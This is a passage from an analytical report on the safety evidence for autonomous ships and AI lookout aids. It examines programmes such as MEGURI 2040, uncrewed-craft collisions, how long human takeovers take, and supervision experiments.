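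The Research Council of Norway's *SAFE Maritime Autonomous TEchnology* describes a project that aimed to "demonstrate and document increased safety and efficiency" in commercial ferry operation. The closing summary lists a system, an assurance framework and contributions to DNV's class rules, but does not report any change in safety. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* says the partners tested the system in simulators and on the ferry, but gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. DNV was a partner in the project and would also certify such systems, so independent figures would be especially useful. The project's most informative published result is about the navigators and comes from a simulator. It appears below with the other experiments on supervision.

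### MEGURI 2040 and Zhi Fei

Japan has the most ambitious programme for putting autonomous ships into commercial service. The Nippon Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, launched MEGURI 2040 in 2020 to deal with crew shortages and reduce accidents caused by human error. According to NYK (2026), a participating shipping company, the four ships in the programme's second stage are two container ships (one newly built), a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship and a passenger ferry that serves remote islands.

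All four ships passed inspection by Japan's transport ministry and operate commercially at "Level 4", according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The inspection is better evidence than a company's own demonstration because a public authority could have refused to pass the ships. But it doesn't measure how often they fail. Even a year without a serious accident on any of the four would only support a rate below three accidents every four years per ship.

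"Level 4" also suggests that these ships carry fewer people than they do. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a fire drill aboard the new container ship Genbu with 6 people, compared with 8 or 9 in current operation. The drill was meant to test whether a smaller crew could still respond to a fire. It is sensible to check this before reducing the crew, and the answer is unrelated to how well a network recognises boats.

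The role of the shore centres is also unclear. The Nippon Foundation reports that a fixed centre and a mobile one supported the ships' commercial operations and can assist several vessels at once. Yet *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026), a study from the same programme, describes remote operators as "not yet in service". These accounts can both be true if the centres only advise and the people aboard keep command. Remote operators had a larger role in Kato's study, where they decided when to take evasive action and carried it out, although the people aboard kept ultimate responsibility. If the centres now in use only advise, the service record is evidence about autonomous navigation with a crew aboard and help from shore, but only weak evidence about replacing the crew with remote operators.

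The public descriptions do not identify which functions on these ships are learned. For the safety assessment, JSTRA (2026), Japan's ship technology research association, used a fast simulator connected to planners that ran each company's own avoidance algorithm. These planners could be hand-written, learned or a mix of both. Until the companies disclose which, the ships' good record is not evidence for or against learned manoeuvring.

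The Zhi Fei, a Chinese container ship about 117 metres long, began service along the coast near Qingdao in 2022. Its developer says it has crewed, remote-controlled and autonomous modes. A year of trading in crewed mode would provide no evidence about the other two, so it is more useful to know how many hours the ship ran in each mode, and how often and why a person took over.

None of these accounts mentions a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The trial of the 17-ton Sim2Sea boat is therefore the main example in this report of such a policy steering a real vessel, and most of the obstacles in that trial were virtual.

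### AI lookout aids on crewed ships

Far more ships carry learned components that only give warnings. Orca AI sells a system that recognises vessels in camera images and alerts the officer on watch. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, published in September 2026, describes how Torsten Pedersen expanded the system's use from small trials to 100 ships at the container-ship owner Seaspan.

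Pedersen's team also analysed the recordings later to see how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure. They gave captains feedback and praised those who did exceptionally well. Some risky patterns came from the decisions of local pilots, so the team shared the data with them too. The article reports "immediate safety improvements" but gives no figures.

The improvement may be real but have little to do with the neural network's live warnings. Captains received detailed feedback at the same time, and they knew the company was studying their manoeuvres. Recording radar and position data without any learned component, and then coaching the captains, might have achieved much of the same effect.

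If a company coaches the captains whose ships had the most near misses, those ships can appear to improve by chance. Suppose 100 equally safe ships each have four near misses a year on average, with random variation. About five of them will have eight or more in a given year. If the company coaches those five captains, their ships will average four the following year, a fall of at least half, even if the coaching has no effect.

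Another problem arises if the lookout system itself counts close encounters, because the count then omits any boat that the network misses. A software update that made the network worse at detecting small boats could reduce the number of recorded near misses. There may also be no comparable count from before the system was installed. A percentage that the seller calculates from its own recordings would have these weaknesses however many ships it covered.

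An owner could run a much better comparison at little extra cost. All ships would carry the cameras, but a random half would have the warnings switched off for the first six months. Crews in both halves would receive the same coaching. Passing distances would come from radar and AIS, so the count would not depend on the network. People would need to review a sample of the video for small boats without AIS. A rollout to 100 ships takes months anyway, so the owner would only have to choose the order at random.

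Any test of the aid would have to count near misses, because collisions are too rare. Suppose a serious collision happens once in 200 ship-years. A fleet of 100 ships would then have a 61% chance of a year without one, even if the aid had no effect. Showing that the rate was below one in 200 ship-years would take 600 ship-years without a serious collision, or six years for the whole fleet.

Even a well-measured benefit on crewed ships would not show that the network could keep the look-out alone. Suppose an officer misses 1 boat in 100, the network misses 1 in 10, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 1 in 1,000, a tenth as many as the officer alone, but the network alone would miss ten times as many as the officer. The benefit also depends on the officer continuing to look. If officers come to rely on the network and miss 1 boat in 10 themselves, the pair misses 1 in 100,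 the same as an attentive officer without the network.

The system's advocates mostly make the more modest claim. Pedersen told The Maritime Executive that the technology cannot replace investment in capable crews, and that he does not expect to see crewless ships in his lifetime outside trials. Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, also expects people to stay involved. Both have an interest in the product's reputation, but neither presents the Seaspan experience as evidence for removing the watch officer.

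### Accidents with uncrewed craft

On 10 August 2024 a 45-foot motor yacht ran into an uncrewed research craft on Lake Erie. The craft was stuck in the yacht's starboard propeller unit, and rescuers towed the two ashore together, according to NOAA (2024), the US ocean and atmosphere agency that operated the craft. One person had a minor injury, and the research craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

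The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the collision in October 2026, and Schuler (2026) summarises them in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. The craft was in a mode that returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. It could not assess or avoid nearby traffic, and it had no means of sounding a warning. A remote pilot was watching from shore, but the investigators judged this monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions.

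The craft had no learned component that could have been at fault. The investigators concluded that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring together left it without a proper look-out. The accident is therefore direct evidence against assuming that a person at a screen is keeping a look-out merely by being there.

Uncrewed craft also have to be visible to other vessels, and a learned detector on the other vessel would have difficulty spotting one like this. The hull was 15.7 feet long and rose only about a foot above the water. At half a nautical mile, it would measure about 9 pixels by half a pixel in the ship's camera described earlier. The investigators thought the radar and AIS equipment usual on local pleasure boats would be unlikely to detect it either. They recommended that NOAA test its craft against the kinds of traffic those craft are likely to meet, and match the monitoring to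 each craft's actual autonomy.

A similar collision happened in British waters on 19 September 2025, when the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend hit X18, an uncrewed survey craft 4.58 metres long, in a wind farm off Felixstowe. X18 sank, but nobody was hurt. The *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, records a clear sky and low sun. Investigators have considered whether the vessels were visible to each other and able to communicate, but had not published a cause by September 2026. The low sun could have dazzled a person or a camera, and the interim report does not support one explanation over the other.

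Reuters reported in August 2025 on two more accidents in the US Navy's tests off California. In one, a drone boat stalled and another ran into its side and jumped over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Its report relied partly on unnamed sources and does not establish whether a neural network contributed. A faulty connection between two programs would be an ordinary software fault, the kind that the methods in IEC 61508 are meant to prevent.

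These cases do not show that learned components are safe either. Few crewless vessels depend on them, and a missed detection normally causes an accident only when every other safeguard also fails. On a crewed ship, an officer who sees a boat that the system missed may turn to avoid it and never report the miss. After a collision, investigators can tell whether a network failed only if the ship has kept the raw images as well as the list of detected objects, because the list looks the same whether the network missed a boat or the sea was empty.

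### How long a takeover takes

The case for many of these ships depends on a person being able to step in, and the MASS Code calls for that person to have "ample time". The best available figures for merchant ships come from junior officers calling the master to the bridge, an ordinary event that resembles a takeover. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about these calls in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025).

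| Situation | Time to reach the bridge and understand | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | – |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

These averages leave time to spare, but 9 of the 47 masters reported needing 5 minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The longest answers were 10 minutes, and more experienced masters did not report shorter times.

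The figures are based on recollection, and the sample is small. A remote operator already at the controls would not have to walk to a bridge, so the times may be too long for a shore centre. But the masters had an officer there to explain what was happening, whereas a person who takes over from software has only automatic messages and alarms. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters called the officer's handover effective, while 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic messages and alarms and 11 called them ineffective.

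In the worked crossing encounter, such a person would have enough time. The autonomous system in Kato's study raised an alert when another vessel would pass too close within 12 minutes. Under that rule, the alert would sound when the target was 3 nautical miles away. By the earlier calculation, a gentle backup turn must start at least 7.3 minutes before the collision. The operator would therefore have 4.7 minutes to understand the situation and act, which is enough for someone who needs 3 minutes but not for someone who needs 5.

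A small boat first detected at half a nautical mile is 2 minutes away. The next table uses the same slow-turning ship as the previous section and assumes the system alerts the operator immediately.

| Delay before the operator orders a 30-degree turn | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The centres of the vessels pass about 145 metres apart |
| 20 seconds | About 100 metres |
| 60 seconds | About 30 metres, so a 175-metre ship hits the boat |
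| 2.9 minutes | The collision happened almost a minute earlier |

An operator therefore cannot make up for late detection unless already watching and able to decide within seconds. In such encounters, the ship has to act by itself or the sensors have to detect the boat sooner. Software could also slow the ship as soon as it detects something, before anyone knows what it is, though a heavy ship loses little speed in a minute.

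### Experiments on supervision

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* tested the short times directly. For this 2024 study, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues put 32 people through two simulated emergencies each. In the first, the automation detected the danger and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice it. The researchers varied five things:

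- whether the participant was a navigator or a computer gamer
- whether the participant had monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes
- whether there were one or three vessels
- whether 20 or 60 seconds were available
- whether a decision support system was available

Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance.

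The last result is mildly reassuring, but 30 minutes is an eighth of a four-hour watch, and participants in an experiment expect something to happen, while an operator on a quiet route may wait weeks for an event. The five factors, with two settings each, give 32 combinations, as many as there were participants. The experiment can therefore estimate the average effect of each factor, but it gives much weaker evidence about how the factors combine, for instance whether having three vessels matters most when only 20 seconds remain.

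SAFEMATE's simulator experiment examined the risk that people take over when they should not. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight encounters based on real ferry traffic in a Norwegian fjord. The system warned them, showed its planned route on a chart and carried out the manoeuvre one to two minutes later unless they intervened. Independent experts had judged beforehand that intervention was necessary in half of the encounters.

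The seven officers did well in simple traffic and less well in complex traffic. One officer intervened in seven of the eight encounters, including all four that required it. Another intervened in only two, and so missed at least two of the four that required it. In one encounter that needed no intervention, and in which the system would have been safer alone, five officers took over and two of them brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. Interviews afterwards showed that these officers had not noticed this and believed they had acted adequately.

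The experiment is small, and the officers were new to the system. Its encounters were much harder than most of a voyage. The rate of mistakes therefore can't be transferred to ships in service, but the two kinds of mistake can be put into a simple model. Let $e$ be the share of encounters that the automation would get wrong, $s$ the share of those that the supervisor corrects, $u$ the share of correct manoeuvres that the supervisor interrupts without need, and $h$ the share of such interruptions that end badly. The failure rate with a supervisor is

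$$e(1-s)+(1-e)\,u\,h.$$

Suppose a human supervisor corrects 70% of the automation's errors and interrupts 5% of its correct manoeuvres, and 5% of those interruptions cause a failure. If the automation errs in 1 encounter in 100, supervision cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.55%. If it errs in 1 in 1,000, the same supervision raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.28%. These numbers are invented, and a supervisor would probably interrupt a reliable system less often. But the example shows why regulators can't assume that supervision helps, and why an approval test has to include encounters in which the supervisor should leave the system alone.

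### One operator and several ships

The savings from crewless shipping depend largely on one person supervising several vessels. The 2025 *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, describes a proposal for one operator to supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about 10 minutes of each hour on each. If a small boat appears two minutes from collision at a random moment, the operator will be inspecting that ship at some point during those two minutes only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the operator depends entirely on an alarm, which will not sound if the network fails to detect the boat.

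The review adds that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively. In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could supervise several vessels robustly under realistic conditions. Since then, the Japanese centres have supported several ships in commercial operation. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian centre has also supervised three ships at once: the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two vessels of the grocery group ASKO. These reports establish that an operator can have several ships on screen, but they do not measure how the operator performs when two of them need help at the same time, which is likely in fog because it affects every ship in the area.

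Research in Japan has begun to collect suitable data. In *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, Murai (2026) describes a replay experiment in which a captain monitored four vessels while sensors recorded eye movements and heartbeat. Kato's study of a single vessel asked 16 experienced officers which skills remote operators need, but did not time their takeovers. The officers considered experience at sea essential, which suggests that the supply of good operators may eventually shrink if ships stop training officers aboard. The simulated conditions were also easy, with daylight, visibility of at least 10 nautical miles, light winds and data-link interruptions of no more than 2 seconds.

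A longer interruption of the link leaves the ship without its remote operator. In a study for the Dutch authorities, MARIN recommends that a competent operator stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback for a total loss of connection, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Some ships rely on remote operators because their learned components are not trusted to work alone. If the link fails, such a ship must rely on those components, possibly in a situation the operator was there to handle.

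Even with a good link, an operator gets less information from a screen than from a ship's bridge. The review describes a simulator test in which a navigator with a narrow camera view slowed down before turning sharply. The navigator said that with a full view they could have assessed the situation earlier. The manoeuvre was safe, but a ship that slows down whenever its operator is unsure will be hard for others to predict.

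Hazard studies of automated ships also rarely consider the shore centre explicitly, according to Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*. They propose a reusable database of technical and human hazards, so that a developer who connects a new ship to an existing centre does not have to identify them all again.

### Whether explanations help

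A common proposal is to have the system explain its manoeuvres. The review found that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust, and that much design guidance rests on untested opinion. Researchers aim for trust that matches the system's reliability rather than simply more trust, because an officer who trusts a detector that misses kayaks is worse off than one who doubts it.

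The unsafe actions listed in the review are concentrated around handovers and emergencies, when people have the least time to read an explanation. Many experiments test calmer situations. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) asked participants to accept or decline manoeuvres, each shown with an explanation of why the system chose it over an alternative, and expressly did not assess how quickly people could react. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed seafarers about trust and usefulness, and called the system a "maritime assistant" to avoid prejudice against AI. Such studies can show which displays people find clear, but they can't establish that a person would intervene correctly at sea.

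In the SAFEMATE experiment, seven officers rated how well they understood the system's reasoning, and their ratings had no clear connection with how often they made the right decision. With so few officers, a moderate connection could easily have gone undetected, but developers should still measure decisions as well as asking officers whether they understood the system.

For learned perception, the most useful explanation may be a plain display of every object the system has detected. An operator who sees a boat on the video with no mark around it knows that the system planned its manoeuvre without accounting for that boat. A written reason such as "turning to pass behind the tanker" would not reveal the omission. The display would not help if the operator can't see the boat either. The SAFEMATE researchers proposed testing such a display by letting the system overlook some vessels and comparing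 how well officers perform with and without the markings.

### What casualty records and seafarers add

The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, published the first findings of its STEER project in November 2026, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology*. The project reviewed 471 casualties from 2005 to 2025 and concluded that technology often shifts risk instead of removing it. In 43.1% of the cases, at least one human-factor cause was linked to equipment or workplace conditions.

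Technology was the direct cause in only 35 cases, or about 7%. Of those, 89% also involved failures of safety management and 77% inadequate resources. Technology-related casualties more often involved people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring a system than broken hardware. A learned lookout aid could fit this pattern without a technical fault, for example if a crew silenced it after too many false alarms.

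These findings concern marine technology in general, and few ships carried learned components for most of the period. A review of casualties also cannot count the accidents that technology prevented, so it can show that a risk moved but not whether the total rose or fell. The estimate that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions, which the 2025 review repeats, has the same limitation. Nobody files a report when an officer notices a fishing boat that the equipment missed and alters course, so the estimate does not show how many collisions would happen without officers.

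According to the Institute, seafarers object to systems that are hard to use or poorly supported, too many alarms, controls that differ from one ship to the next, and too little time to learn the systems, rather than to new technology as such. Several of these complaints are directly relevant to takeovers. An officer who joins a ship with an unfamiliar lookout system needs to know which objects it tends to miss and what its alarms mean before the first late detection, because two minutes is too little time to learn either.
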